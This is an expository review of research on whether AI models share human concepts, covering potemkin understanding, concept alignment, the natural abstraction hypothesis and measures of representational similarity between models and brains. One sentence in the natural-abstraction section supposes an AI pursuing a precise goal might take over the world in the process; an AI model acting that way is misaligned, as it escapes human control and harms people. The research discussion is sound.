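# Shared Human Concepts in AI Models: Evidence from Representational Convergence and from Non-Human Failures

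## What sharing a human concept could mean

A concept is a piece of knowledge that determines what counts as an instance of something, such as which poems are haiku or which animals are wolves. People who share a concept can usually talk about its instances without first agreeing on terms. Researchers in artificial intelligence, psychology and neuroscience now ask whether AI models share human concepts, and their findings seem to conflict.

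*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that learning to predict text can, by itself, give large language models human-like representations of concepts. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes a small failure by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. The model clearly and correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to write in that scheme, it produced words that do not rhyme, and when asked about the result, it correctly said that they did not. It is hard to imagine a person who could explain the scheme and recognize the failed rhyme writing those lines, except by a slip.

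A model's internal representation of meanings can resemble a person's even when the model misuses one of those meanings in a way no person would. Whether these two facts conflict depends on what "sharing a concept" means, and people use the phrase in at least four senses.

### Networks, layers and representations

Nearly all the models are neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum, and outputs the resulting number. The units are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the input (the pixels of a photograph, or numbers that represent pieces of words), each later layer works on the numbers from the layers before it, and the last layer produces the output.

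Training sets a network's weights automatically. The procedure repeatedly compares the network's output with a target, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. For a language model, the target is the next word (strictly, the next word fragment) in existing text. For an image model, it may be a label such as "wolf" or the image's caption. Apart from such labels, nothing in the procedure specifies which concepts to form, and any that the network forms arise because they help with the task.

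As an input passes through the network, each layer produces a list of numbers, one per unit. This list is the layer's *representation* of the input. Researchers use the same word for brains, where the numbers come from recordings of neurons or from scans. A list of a thousand numbers is also a position in a thousand-dimensional space, so researchers can measure how far apart two inputs are. The "map of meanings" is a loose name for the whole arrangement of inputs in that space. Inferring a concept from a representation needs an argument, partly because a concept applies to indefinitely many inputs and a representation is a response to only one.

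### Four senses of sharing

Mancoridis and colleagues use the haiku as an example, and it will do for all four senses. In the version that English-speaking schools teach, a haiku is a poem of three lines with five, seven and five syllables. (Poets quarrel with this, but the simple rule is easier to test.)

In the most obvious sense, two systems share the concept of haiku if they classify the same poems as haiku. Mancoridis and colleagues state this formally. Let X be the set of all strings relevant to a concept. An interpretation is a function f that labels each string in X as a valid use of the concept (1) or not (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. A person has understood haiku if their f equals f*. No examiner can check all of X, so examiners check a few well-chosen strings and rely on people going wrong in few and predictable ways.

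That reliance is risky with a machine. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) cites an image classifier that had attached the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures. As long as every wolf stands in snow and no other animal does, such a classifier sorts the pictures as people do. Similarly, a model that only counted lines would appear to recognize haiku in any anthology where every other poem had more than three lines.

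A model could also share a human concept by relating it to other concepts as people do. A haiku, for example, is a kind of poem, Japanese in origin, shorter than a tanka and more like a sonnet than a recipe. On one view of meaning, such relations make up most of the concept. Piantadosi and Hill defend this view in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), using the example of a postage stamp. Future stamps might sprout wings and fly letters to their destinations, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody who knows the term has considered all these possible stamps, so the set of stamps cannot be what determines the concept. Its role in a larger mental theory probably does. On this view, a language model trained only on text could in principle have such concepts.

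A person or program can easily get a concept's relations to other concepts right without sorting examples correctly, or the reverse. Someone who has read a good deal about Japanese verse but cannot count syllables will know how the haiku relates to other forms but still misjudge actual poems. A short program that counts syllables sorts poems well but has no representation of related forms such as the tanka.

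Two systems can also share a concept in the sense that they ignore the same changes to an input and respond to the same ones. A system has an *invariance* to a change if its representation or response stays the same. A haiku retyped in capitals is still a haiku. It is also still a haiku if "toad" replaces "frog", but "bullfrog" gives the line a syllable too many. Rane and colleagues note that young children who watch an adult pour equal amounts of liquid into a squat glass and a tall one believe that the tall glass holds more. The children lack the adult concept of volume, so they treat a change of shape as a change of amount. With image classifiers, altering a few pixels too slightly for a person to see can change the label completely. A classifier with this weakness may well agree with people about every ordinary photograph.

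The remaining sense is consistent use. A person who understands haiku can define one, recognise one and produce one, and these abilities are consistent with each other even when the person has the concept wrong. Somebody who believes that the pattern is 5-8-5, an example from Mancoridis and colleagues, will write haiku that are all wrong in the same way. That person fails at sorting but uses the mistaken concept consistently. GPT-4o's handling of rhyme is odder, because the model defined rhyme correctly, failed to produce one, and then recognised rhyme correctly. The potemkin experiments, named after Potemkin's sham villages, were designed to count such combinations.

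Many people understand what a fugue is but could not write one, so failing to produce an example of a concept is evidence against having it only when the task is easy for anyone who has the concept. A language model also receives text as fragments of spelling, without sound, which may make rhymes and syllables harder for it than its grasp of poetry would suggest.

Consistency remains uneven in later models. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts. Each model had to produce something with a stated property and then, in a separate query, judge whether its output had that property. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when the output was a single valid example and 0.60 when it was a list of examples. A self-consistent model can still be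 wrong. On a set of clinical cases, models with higher self-consistency also reproduced more of the mistakes that physicians had confirmed.

### Why concepts come before values

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act according to what people want or value. Rane and colleagues argue in *Concept Alignment* that this depends on AI systems sharing human concepts, because people state their values in terms of concepts. An adult and a child may both want to divide the juice fairly but disagree about which division is fair, because only the adult has the concept of volume. Similarly, a rule to protect pedestrians won't protect someone the system doesn't count as a pedestrian. The paper attributes a self-driving Uber's fatal collision with a pedestrian to the system's lack of a concept of jaywalking.

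Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, had already worked the argument out for one setting, inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to act so as to collect reward. The inverse problem is to watch somebody act and infer what they find rewarding. The observer sees a path ζ and reasons backwards to a reward function R by Bayes' rule:

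P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) · P(R)

To work out how probable the path is under a given reward, the observer has to assume something about how the person plans. The usual assumption is that they plan more or less optimally with a correct picture, T, of which actions lead where. But people plan with simplified pictures. The paper calls such a picture a construal, T̃, and has the observer infer it together with the reward:

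P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃)

Suppose Alice wants coffee and much prefers the bakery to the fast-food place. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that can only be reached through a building she doesn't realise is unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food place. An observer who assumes she knows the whole layout will conclude that she prefers fast food. In a maze version of the story, the simulated walker reached the preferred goal in only one of three mazes, and the standard method confidently inferred the wrong preference. The method that also inferred the walker's construal of the maze inferred the right preference. So did 70 of 100 human participants, compared with 98 or 99 in the three easier scenarios.

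The researchers also derive an upper bound on how much the mistake can reduce performance. The bound is the product of the largest mismatch between T and T̃, the largest possible reward, and γ/(1−γ)², where γ (between 0 and 1) is the fraction of its weight that a reward keeps with each step of delay. This last factor rises from 90 at γ = 0.9 to 9,900 at γ = 0.99. Even a slight conceptual mismatch can therefore do great harm in a far-sighted task, though an upper bound doesn't predict how much harm to expect.

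This is good support for part of the argument. Alice has the concept of an unlocked building but doesn't know that this building is unlocked, so the experiment concerns what people notice and believe at least as much as what concepts they have. The remedy is for the observer to model her picture of the town, which it can do while keeping a better picture of its own. The result shows that an AI system needs to be able to represent human concepts, but not that it must also do its own thinking in them.

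### The natural abstraction hypothesis

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, AI systems will learn many human concepts without anyone having to build them in. The alignment researcher John Wentworth set out the hypothesis in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021). It starts from the observation that most detail in the world has no effect at a distance. For example, to predict how a gas will affect its surroundings, you need its temperature, pressure and volume, but hardly ever the position of a molecule. The hypothesis is that such compact summaries exist for most systems, that they are the concepts people use, and that a wide range of learners will arrive at roughly the same ones.

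Chan, Lang and Jenner illustrate the intuition in *Natural Abstractions* (2023) with a mouse fleeing a cat. The mouse must track where the cat is heading but can ignore the movement of each hair, because noise drowns out any effect of the hairs before it reaches the mouse. The same would hold for a creature with quite different aims. *Natural Abstractions* also identifies an important further claim, that the set of natural concepts is roughly discrete. A learner could describe a turning gear by its speed, its temperature, or any weighted mixture of the two. If learners settled on arbitrary mixtures, an AI system might hold a concept very close to a human one but never quite the same. Children need only a few examples to learn a word, which suggests that humans, at least, don't settle on arbitrary mixtures.

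Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when translation between two sets of concepts is guaranteed to work. Suppose Alice and Bob make identical predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but explain them by different hidden variables, or latents. Each latent must account for everything that connects X₁ and X₂, so that given the latent, X₁ carries no further information about X₂. Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's latent is, exactly when one can also work out hers from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone.

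The condition is sufficient because Bob's latent must contain any information that X₁ and X₂ both reveal. It is necessary because Bob could choose either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, so Alice's must be computable from each. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium qualifies, since any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals it and, once it is known, distant chunks give no further information about each other. The theorem still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. But latents of this kind do not exist for every pair of observables, and even when Alice's concept is computable from Bob's, Bob may never compute it.

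People disagree about how widely this applies. In the discussion under Wentworth's 2021 post, one reader pointed to cultures and academic fields that divide the same subject matter into different concepts. Another found the idea more plausible for trees than for justice, since human ideas of justice probably depend on social instincts with a long and accidental history. Wentworth replied that needs and values influence which of the available concepts a mind adopts, but not which are available. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on a University of Chicago website, predicts that advanced AI will keep human-like concepts of perceptible things such as chairs and dogs, but outgrow human concepts in physics and mathematics. It identifies no clear pressure towards agreement on concepts that people invent for a purpose, such as the pawn in chess.

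Like the pawn, the haiku is a human convention, since nothing in physics favours seventeen syllables. A language model may still learn the concept because the people whose text it predicts use it (a reader in the same discussion made this point about English captions on pictures). This complicates the evidence, because a match between a language model and a person may result from the model's training on human writing and tell us little about concepts that any learner would find.

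Shared concepts would not by themselves give shared values, just as a locksmith and a burglar can have the same concept of a lock but different aims. Wentworth acknowledges this about his own programme. He says that an AI system with a precise specification of "strawberry on a plate" as its goal would produce an actual strawberry on a plate, but might take over the world in the process. As Chan, Lang and Jenner understand Wentworth's view, simple internal representations of many human concepts would still make it easier to inspect what a system is doing, even if human values are not themselves natural abstractions.

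### Two kinds of evidence

One of the two kinds of evidence on whether models share human concepts comes from studies of convergence. These studies compare the internal activity of models with that of other models and of brains, or compare how models and people judge similarity, and test whether the likeness grows as models improve. They are mainly evidence about relations between concepts, because they measure how a system arranges many items with respect to each other. The natural abstraction hypothesis must also be judged on this evidence; Wentworth insists that it concerns internal structure, and that two systems could give identical answers while differing inside. The studies are weaker evidence about how a model uses a concept. Rane and colleagues warn in *Concept Alignment* that a match between representations does not guarantee that a model uses a concept in a human-like way.

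Studies of non-human failure look at models' behavior, which bears on sorting and consistent use. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), a talk abstract, argues that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any naturally intelligent system, and that these patterns reveal essential aspects of the word "concept" that earlier work mostly overlooked. Both kinds of study can test invariance, because an experimenter can change an input and check whether the model's answer or its internal representation changes.

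## How likeness between representations is measured

Two networks can't be compared by showing both the same picture and matching their responses unit by unit, first with first and second with second, even if they have the same design and learned from the same data. The order of units within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two units, along with all the weights leading into and out of them, leaves what the network computes unchanged. Similar units therefore need not end up in the same positions when two training runs start from different random weights, and networks of different designs usually don't even have the same number of units.

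A brain scan records activity in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain many neurons. *Representational geometry*, a review of brain research, points out that comparing brain activity directly with a network's would require a mapping between the voxels or neurons and the network's units. Such a mapping can be hard to find, and finding it generally requires a separate set of experimental data.

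Like reordering, an invertible linear mixing of a layer's units can be harmless. The next layer typically begins by taking weighted sums of those units' values, so a suitable change in its weights can undo the mixing. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) used this fact in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* to ask which differences a measure of similarity should ignore. Researchers disagree about the answer, which is one reason several measures are in use.

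In the formulas below, X is a table of one system's activity, with a row for each of n inputs and a column for each unit. Y is the table for the other system, with the same inputs in the same order but any number of columns. The researcher has subtracted each column's mean, so every column in both tables averages zero.

### Four measures

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids matching units by comparing distances. Within each system, the researcher computes a distance d between the responses to every pair of inputs, often one minus their correlation. The score is the rank correlation between the two lists of distances:

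RSA(X, Y) = rank correlation of d(xᵢ, xⱼ) with d(yᵢ, yⱼ), over all pairs i < j

Here xᵢ is row i of X. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, a study of human vision, used 24 objects. Brain scans, scalp electrodes and network layers produce data in different units, but each gives one distance for every pair of objects, 276 in all, and these lists of distances are easy to correlate.

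RSA ignores the number and order of units, the overall scale, and any distortion that preserves the rank order of the distances. It is sensitive to the large-scale layout because the score depends mostly on pairs of items that are far apart. Among 1,000 items there are 499,500 pairs, and very few of them are close neighbours.

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) also compares how two systems arrange the items, but uses dot products instead of distances:

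CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator measures how strongly each unit of one system varies with each unit of the other, squared and summed over all pairs. Kornblith and colleagues show that multiplying the two systems' item-by-item similarity tables entry by entry and adding the products gives the same number. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1.

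Rotations (mixings of the units that preserve every distance) and uniform changes of scale leave CKA unchanged, but stretching particular directions can change it. CKA also gives much more weight to matches between high-variance directions. Two matching directions that each carry a tenth of the leading direction's variance add only a hundredth as much to the numerator as a matching pair of leading directions. In networks trained to sort small photographs into ten classes, Kornblith and colleagues found that the part of a late layer shared between training runs had only about ten dimensions, out of 64 units. High CKA between such layers may reflect little more than the ten labels.

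Because of this weighting, systems that carry identical information can score well below 1. Suppose one layer has two uncorrelated units of equal variance, and another has nine copies of the first unit and one of the second. Their CKA is about 0.78. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows more generally that duplicated, rescaled or redundant features can lower both CKA and RSA for systems that otherwise match exactly.

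The mutual nearest-neighbour score looks only at who is close to whom. For each input i, the researcher finds its k nearest neighbours in each system, N_X(i) and N_Y(i), and counts how many appear in both sets:

mKNN(X, Y) = (1/n) · Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

A nearest-neighbour score ignores exact distances and how items beyond the neighbourhood are arranged. It tests for finer likeness when the items are more densely packed. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, give the example of a photograph of a car. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour may be the only other car, so an image model and a language model will agree on it. In a large collection, the image model may retrieve a car in the same pose, while the language model retrieves a caption about the same make of car. The score then falls, although neither choice is wrong.

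The remaining measure, the linear encoding model, does allow units to be matched up, by fitting the match to data. Let X be a model's activity and Y the recordings from a brain, with one column for each recording site. The researcher looks for a table of weights B that predicts each site as a weighted sum of the model's units:

B = the table that minimises ‖Y_train − X_train B‖² + λ‖B‖²

The last term penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The brain score is the correlation between the predictions X_test B and the recordings Y_test, usually averaged over sites. The test inputs must be new, because otherwise a layer of 1,024 units would fit the recorded responses to 500 pictures perfectly, whatever the layer represented. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure unaffected by invertible linear mixing gives the same score to every layer with at least as many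 units as there are inputs, provided that the layer's responses to those inputs are linearly independent.

Apart from the effect of the penalty, an encoding model's score does not change if the AI model's units are stretched or mixed by any invertible linear transformation. The encoding model also predicts in only one direction, from the AI model to the brain. Features that the AI model has and the brain lacks barely lower the score, because the fit can give them weights near zero.

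### A worked example

Two of these measures can disagree almost completely about as few as six items in three close pairs. Suppose that in system 1 the items lie along a line, with wolf and dog at 0 and 1, chair and stool at 10 and 11, and haiku and tanka at 30 and 31. System 2 swaps the last two pairs, so haiku and tanka are at 10 and 11, and chair and stool are at 30 and 31.

| Distance between | System 1 | System 2 |
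|---|---|---|
| The two items of a pair (3 distances) | 1 | 1 |
| P and Q items (4 distances) | 9 to 11 | 29 to 31 |
| P and R items (4 distances) | 29 to 31 | 9 to 11 |
| Q and R items (4 distances) | 19 to 21 | 19 to 21 |

Every item has the same nearest neighbour in both systems, so the neighbour score at k = 1 is the maximum of 1. The wolf, for example, stays next to the dog, and the chair stays next to the stool. But eight of the 15 distances have moved between the short and long ends of the list, and the rank correlation is about 0.04. Linear CKA, which for items on a line is the squared correlation of their positions, is about 0.02.

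The score also depends on k, which the researcher chooses. At k = 2, each item has one of its two neighbours in common across the systems, so the score is 0.5. At k = 3, the score is one third, below the 0.6 that random choice among the five possible neighbours would give. The same two systems can therefore appear to agree perfectly or less than chance would predict. All of these scores are correct, because the systems agree about which things belong together but disagree about how the groups relate. Anyone who claims that two systems "represent the world alike" has to specify which kind of agreement they mean.

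### Likeness by chance

Two layers that have nothing to do with each other can still get a high score. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, derive two reasons for this. (The hypothesis in the title is that networks of all kinds are converging on one representation of the world.)

CKA scores depend partly on width, the number of units in a layer. If two layers are independent random noise and every unit has variance 1, a unit from one layer and a unit from the other will still vary together a little by chance. Over n inputs, their average squared covariance is 1/(n − 1). CKA adds up these squares over all pairs of units, so for layers of widths d₁ and d₂ the total is d₁d₂/(n − 1). After division by the denominator, the chance level of CKA grows roughly as d/n, width over sample size. For two noise layers of equal width d, it is about d/(n +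 d), which is one half when there are as many units as inputs. Real layers concentrate their variance in fewer directions than noise does, so their chance level is usually lower, but it still rises with width.

The false agreement comes from the diagonals of the similarity tables. In a wide layer, each item is far more similar to itself than to any other item, so both tables have large values on the diagonal and match there even if they match nowhere else. RSA leaves out the diagonal, and in simulations by Gröger and colleagues its chance level stayed near zero.

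This inflation of CKA also occurs when two systems are related. The paper constructs pairs of representations with a fixed true CKA, such as 0.25, and proves that the measured value approaches 1 as the layers get wider while the number of inputs stays the same. The effect also appears in trained image models: with the same 1,024 images throughout, the CKA that a pair of models had to exceed to rule out chance rose with their combined width (a correlation of 0.88).

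The neighbour score has a much lower chance level, which doesn't depend on the width of the representations. Each item has n − 1 possible neighbours. If k neighbours were picked at random for each system, the two sets would share k²/(n − 1) neighbours on average, which is a share of k/(n − 1). For k = 10 and n = 1,024, a common choice in this literature, that share is about 0.0098.

The other source of false similarity is depth. Researchers rarely know in advance which layer of one model to compare with which layer of another, so they often compute the score for every pair of layers and report the best. Two models of 30 layers each offer 900 chances to get lucky. Gröger and colleagues bound the effect for M pairs of layers:

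expected best score ≤ μ + C · σ · √(log M)

Here μ is the average chance score, σ describes its spread and C is a constant. Going from two layers per model to 128 raises M from 4 to 16,384, and √(log M) from about 1.2 to 3.1. The formula gives an upper limit, and there are fewer independent tries than pairs because neighbouring layers resemble each other. Still, when the researchers filled simulated models with noise, the best raw CKA was higher at 128 layers than at two. Large models tend to be wider and deeper than small ones, so a chart of raw CKA against model size can slope upwards even if the models' representations are not converging.

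The correction they propose measures the chance level directly. The researcher first computes the score as usual, including the search for the best pair of layers if the study reports that pair's score, and then proceeds as follows.

1. Shuffle the rows of one system's table, so that the picture of a wolf now lines up with, say, the caption for a teapot. Every layer of that model gets the same shuffle. This leaves each system's width, depth and internal arrangement intact and destroys only the correspondence between them.
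2. Recompute the same summary on the shuffled data. If the study reports the best of 900 layer pairs, search all 900 again and keep the best. Repeat with fresh shuffles, 200 times in the main simulations.
3. Put the real score and the 200 shuffled scores in order, and take the value 95% of the way up (the 191st of 201) as the threshold τ. Unrelated systems will exceed it at most 5% of the time.
4. Rescale the real score s so that the threshold becomes 0 and perfect similarity stays at 1: calibrated score = (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

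Suppose a pair of wide models has a raw score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50, while a pair of narrow models has a raw score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.10. The calibrated scores are 0.20 and 0.33, so the narrow pair scores higher after calibration.

An easy mistake in step 2 is to correct each pair of layers separately and then take the best score. In the simulations, this still left scores inflated because the search itself was not corrected. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) follows the procedure above, applying each shuffle to all layers and then repeating the search. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) describes an earlier algebraic correction for CKA alone. Shuffling closely reproduces its results and also works for measures that have no such formula.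 Shuffling affects the evidence on convergence, since it removed much of the link between CKA and model capability but hardly changed the neighbour score.

The method assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If they come in clusters, such as ten photographs of each object, the shuffling has to take the clusters into account. The method also rules out only chance as an explanation for the likeness. If two systems both respond to the length of a sentence, their likeness is real and will pass the test however many shuffles are used, but it isn't evidence of shared concepts. Brain recordings are especially prone to this problem.

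### The noise ceiling

Human data are noisy because people disagree with each other and brains respond differently to the same picture on different occasions. No model can predict this noise, so researchers estimate a noise ceiling, the highest score that the reliability of the data allows.

In THINGS, a large set of human judgements, participants saw photographs of three objects and picked the one least like the others. The photographs came from a set of 1,854. Most triplets went to a single person, but about 30 people judged the same 1,000 triplets. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) used those shared triplets to estimate the ceiling on how well a model could predict people's choices. It predicted each participant's answer from the majority vote of the others, and the prediction was right 67.8% of the time. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the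 time, so a model that scores 60% has covered more than three quarters of the distance from chance to the ceiling.

Brain studies often divide a model's score by the ceiling and report the result as a percentage. This accounts for noise in the data, but it can make a weak prediction look strong. For example, a correlation of 0.30 with a ceiling of 0.32 becomes 94%. Reaching the ceiling shows only that a model has explained all it can in that dataset, and several different models can do so.

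### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

Encoding models and related methods fit many weights before they produce a score. Avitan and Golan tested whether the model that scores best after this fitting is the one whose representation generated the data. Nobody knows the right answer for people, so they used models in place of people.

The study used 20 image models that varied widely in design and training. For each model, the researchers multiplied the activity of the last representational layer by a square table of weights, W, and took the dot products of the results as the similarities between images. Given three images, these similarities determine the probability that each is the odd one out, and the most probable choice is the image left over from the most similar pair. The researchers fitted W to 4.5 million human judgements. For a layer of 1,024 units, W contains more than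 a million adjustable numbers.

The fitting raised the models' accuracy on images held out from the fit from a range of 36.9% to 53.7% to a range of 50.7% to 59.6%, and nearly halved the gap between the best and worst of the 20. The best model before fitting was a vision transformer trained to classify images. Afterwards it was level with a version of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, which had gained almost 12 percentage points.

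In the main experiment, each fitted model in turn stood in for the human participants. The researchers adjusted the randomness of its answers to match the human noise ceiling and used it to generate answers to new triplets. All 20 models, including the one that had generated the answers, then started again from their original representations. Each fitted a new W to part of the artificial data and predicted answers about images left out of the fitting. If the method works, the model that generated the answers should predict them best. The researchers ran 600 such comparisons at each of 18 data set sizes, from 50 to 4.2 million training triplets.

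With a few thousand triplets, the true source won less than 20% of the time (picking a model at random would give 5%). With 100,000, which Avitan and Golan call typical of small-scale experiments, it won less than half the time. Even with 4.2 million, it won less than 80% of the time, and its success rate had levelled off, so more data of the same kind would probably not help much.

Layers with more units have a larger W, so the unequal number of weights could have explained this. But reducing every model to its 500 main directions of variation, which made every W 500 by 500, didn't improve the result. The method also confused models that weren't closely related. In a larger set of 30 models, the winner had the same broad type of training objective as the true source only 73.7% of the time.

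The errors were systematic, and the CLIP model was the one most often wrongly ranked first. Much of the problem seems to come from the fitting, which partly created the likeness that the score was supposed to detect. Before fitting, the models' tables of distances mostly correlated with each other at 0.2 to 0.5. Afterwards they were much more alike, because each had moved towards the arrangement in the human data. The models that had to move furthest were the hardest to identify from their own answers.

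Kornblith and colleagues had found a similar problem when comparing only networks. They trained ten identical networks from different random starts and tried to match each layer to its counterpart in the other networks. Linear CKA, which has no fitted parameters, identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression. Avitan and Golan note that the regression was not tested on held-out inputs, so overfitting may explain its failure. In their own study, which did hold out images, similar failures still occurred.

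Restricting or dropping W made the true source easier to identify but made predictions of human choices worse. A high score after fitting is still evidence that a model contains information from which a linear map can predict people's judgements. It is much weaker evidence that the model itself arranges concepts as people do, or that it does so better than another model with a slightly lower score.

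The simulations cover one behavioural task, and Avitan and Golan caution that the results can't be used to infer how large the problem is for brain recordings, which are continuous and have many dimensions. The simulations also made the test easier in one respect by always including the true source among the candidates, which never happens in a comparison with real people.

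## Whether models grow more alike as they improve

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made the best-known argument that AI models are not just alike but growing more alike. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, they proposed that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. Here the prisoners are the models, and the shadows are data such as photographs and sentences.

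### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. First, every task that a model must perform rules out some representations, so fewer representations work for a thousand tasks than for ten. Second, a large model can express more functions than a small one, so it is more likely to come close to the best representation, if there is one. Third, networks tend to settle on simple fits to their data, and the researchers suppose that this tendency strengthens with size, which would make large models less likely to solve the same tasks in needlessly different ways.

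They also work out a case in which convergence has to happen. Imagine a world made up of separate events, in which each kind of event always produces the same image and the same word, and no two kinds share an image or a word. A learner sees pairs of observations and must tell pairs that occurred close together in time from random pairs. Given enough data and some mild conditions, the best learner of this type arranges its representation f so that

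f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))] + constant

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a nearby pair consists of a and b, and P(a) and P(b) are their individual probabilities. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of a and b, which measures how much more often they occur together than they would if they were unrelated. Suppose red and orange each make up 10% of observations. If they were unrelated, 1% of nearby pairs would be red with orange. If the actual figure is 2%, their pointwise mutual information is log 2, or about 0.69.

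Because each event has exactly one image and one word, the images of red and orange occur together as often as the words do. A learner that sees only images and one that sees only words therefore learn the same similarities between colours. Huh and colleagues mapped colours by how often they occur near each other in photographs, and colour words by their representations in language models. Both maps roughly matched the way people perceive colours.

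Real pictures and captions do not meet the one-to-one condition. The word "apple" leaves open whether the fruit is red or green, as Huh and colleagues note on their project page, and no picture conveys a belief in free speech. They expect models in such cases to grow more alike only up to a limit set by the information that the two inputs share. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions brought language models closer to image models.

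### The original experiment

The main test used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The researchers gave the pictures to image models and the captions to language models, and computed the mutual nearest-neighbour score at k = 10 for the best-matching pair of layers. Language models that predicted text better scored higher with the image models, and the relationship was roughly linear. CLIP, which learns from captions, scored highest, but the trend also appeared with image models trained without captions.

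Even the highest score was low, at about 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and chance is about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with major differences still to explain.

They also compared 78 image models with each other, and those that did well on more of 19 classification tasks were more alike. But 49 of the models had the same small design and training method and differed in their training images, some of which were synthetic. Unusual training data may therefore explain the differences among the weak models as much as their weakness does.

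The result also depends on the measure. Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind of data. They switched to the neighbour score, arguing that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. That is a reasonable defence, but it weakens the link between the experiment and the theory, because in the theory's idealised world the whole table of similarities should match, including the entries for unrelated things.

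### What survives the correction for chance

Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment on 204 pairs of image and language models, using the shuffling method to remove similarity due to chance. For each measure, they then calculated how closely the score followed the language model's capability.

| Measure | Correlation with capability before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
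| CKA with an algebraic correction | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbour score, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour score, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

(A correlation can be high even when the rise is slight, which may be why Huh and colleagues saw so little in CKA.)

All 204 pairs still scored above chance on both kinds of measure, though the growth in likeness mostly disappeared from the global measures. A correlation of 0.45 is not negligible, but the version of CKA that already had an algebraic correction lost its trend completely.

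Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods, meaning which items are near which. The networks seem to agree on which items are neighbours but not on how close they are. A form of CKA tuned to the exact distances between very close items showed no agreement after calibration. Results for video models were similar. The neighbour score rose with the capability of the language model when the video model was large, but small video models limited it.

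The researchers describe their hypothesis as a refinement of the Platonic one, because two representations that match completely also have the same neighbourhoods. But it claims much less than the Platonic one, since two systems can have identical nearest neighbours and almost unrelated overall layouts, as in the earlier example of six items in three pairs.

### Fine detail or broad categories

Koepke and colleagues doubt that the surviving agreement is very local, since a picture's ten nearest neighbours among only 1,024 items (about 1% of them) may not be very close to it. They kept the original 1,024 items as queries but searched for neighbours in a larger collection.

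At k = 10, agreement between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. At k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times the chance level for a collection that large, but it means the models share fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. Most of the remaining matches were near-duplicates that the researchers' filter had missed, such as slightly different crops of the same photograph.

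A score like this might fall as the collection grows, whichever models are compared, so the researchers ran the same test on pairs of models that take the same kind of input. Those scores stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 and at most halved as the collection grew to a million. Poor captions don't explain the difference either. When Gemini, Google's AI model, rewrote the million captions at an average of 478 words each, the scores were higher but still fell as the collection grew.

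Agreement held steady when k, the number of nearest neighbours compared, was kept at 1% of the collection's size. The link between capability and agreement also depended on k. Among a million items, better language models no longer agreed more with the image model about the ten nearest neighbours, but they did agree more about the nearest 10,000.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that the "local" agreement that survives calibration and the "global" agreement whose growth disappears both reflect a shared division of the world into broad categories. They have stronger evidence than Gröger and colleagues on whether the surviving agreement is fine-grained, because the smallest neighbourhood that Gröger and colleagues tested was ten items out of about a thousand. But if both measures detect the same broad categories, it is unclear why only one rises with capability. Perhaps even weak language models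 get the main divisions right, which would leave little room for CKA to rise, while better models place more items in the right category. Neither study tests this explanation.

Koepke and colleagues then used ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, to examine what image and language models share. They used the agreement between pairs of good image models as a ceiling. Agreement between image and language models reached 83 to 92% of that ceiling in CKA, but only 51 to 58% in RSA. This difference is consistent with the extra weight CKA gives to the main directions of variation.

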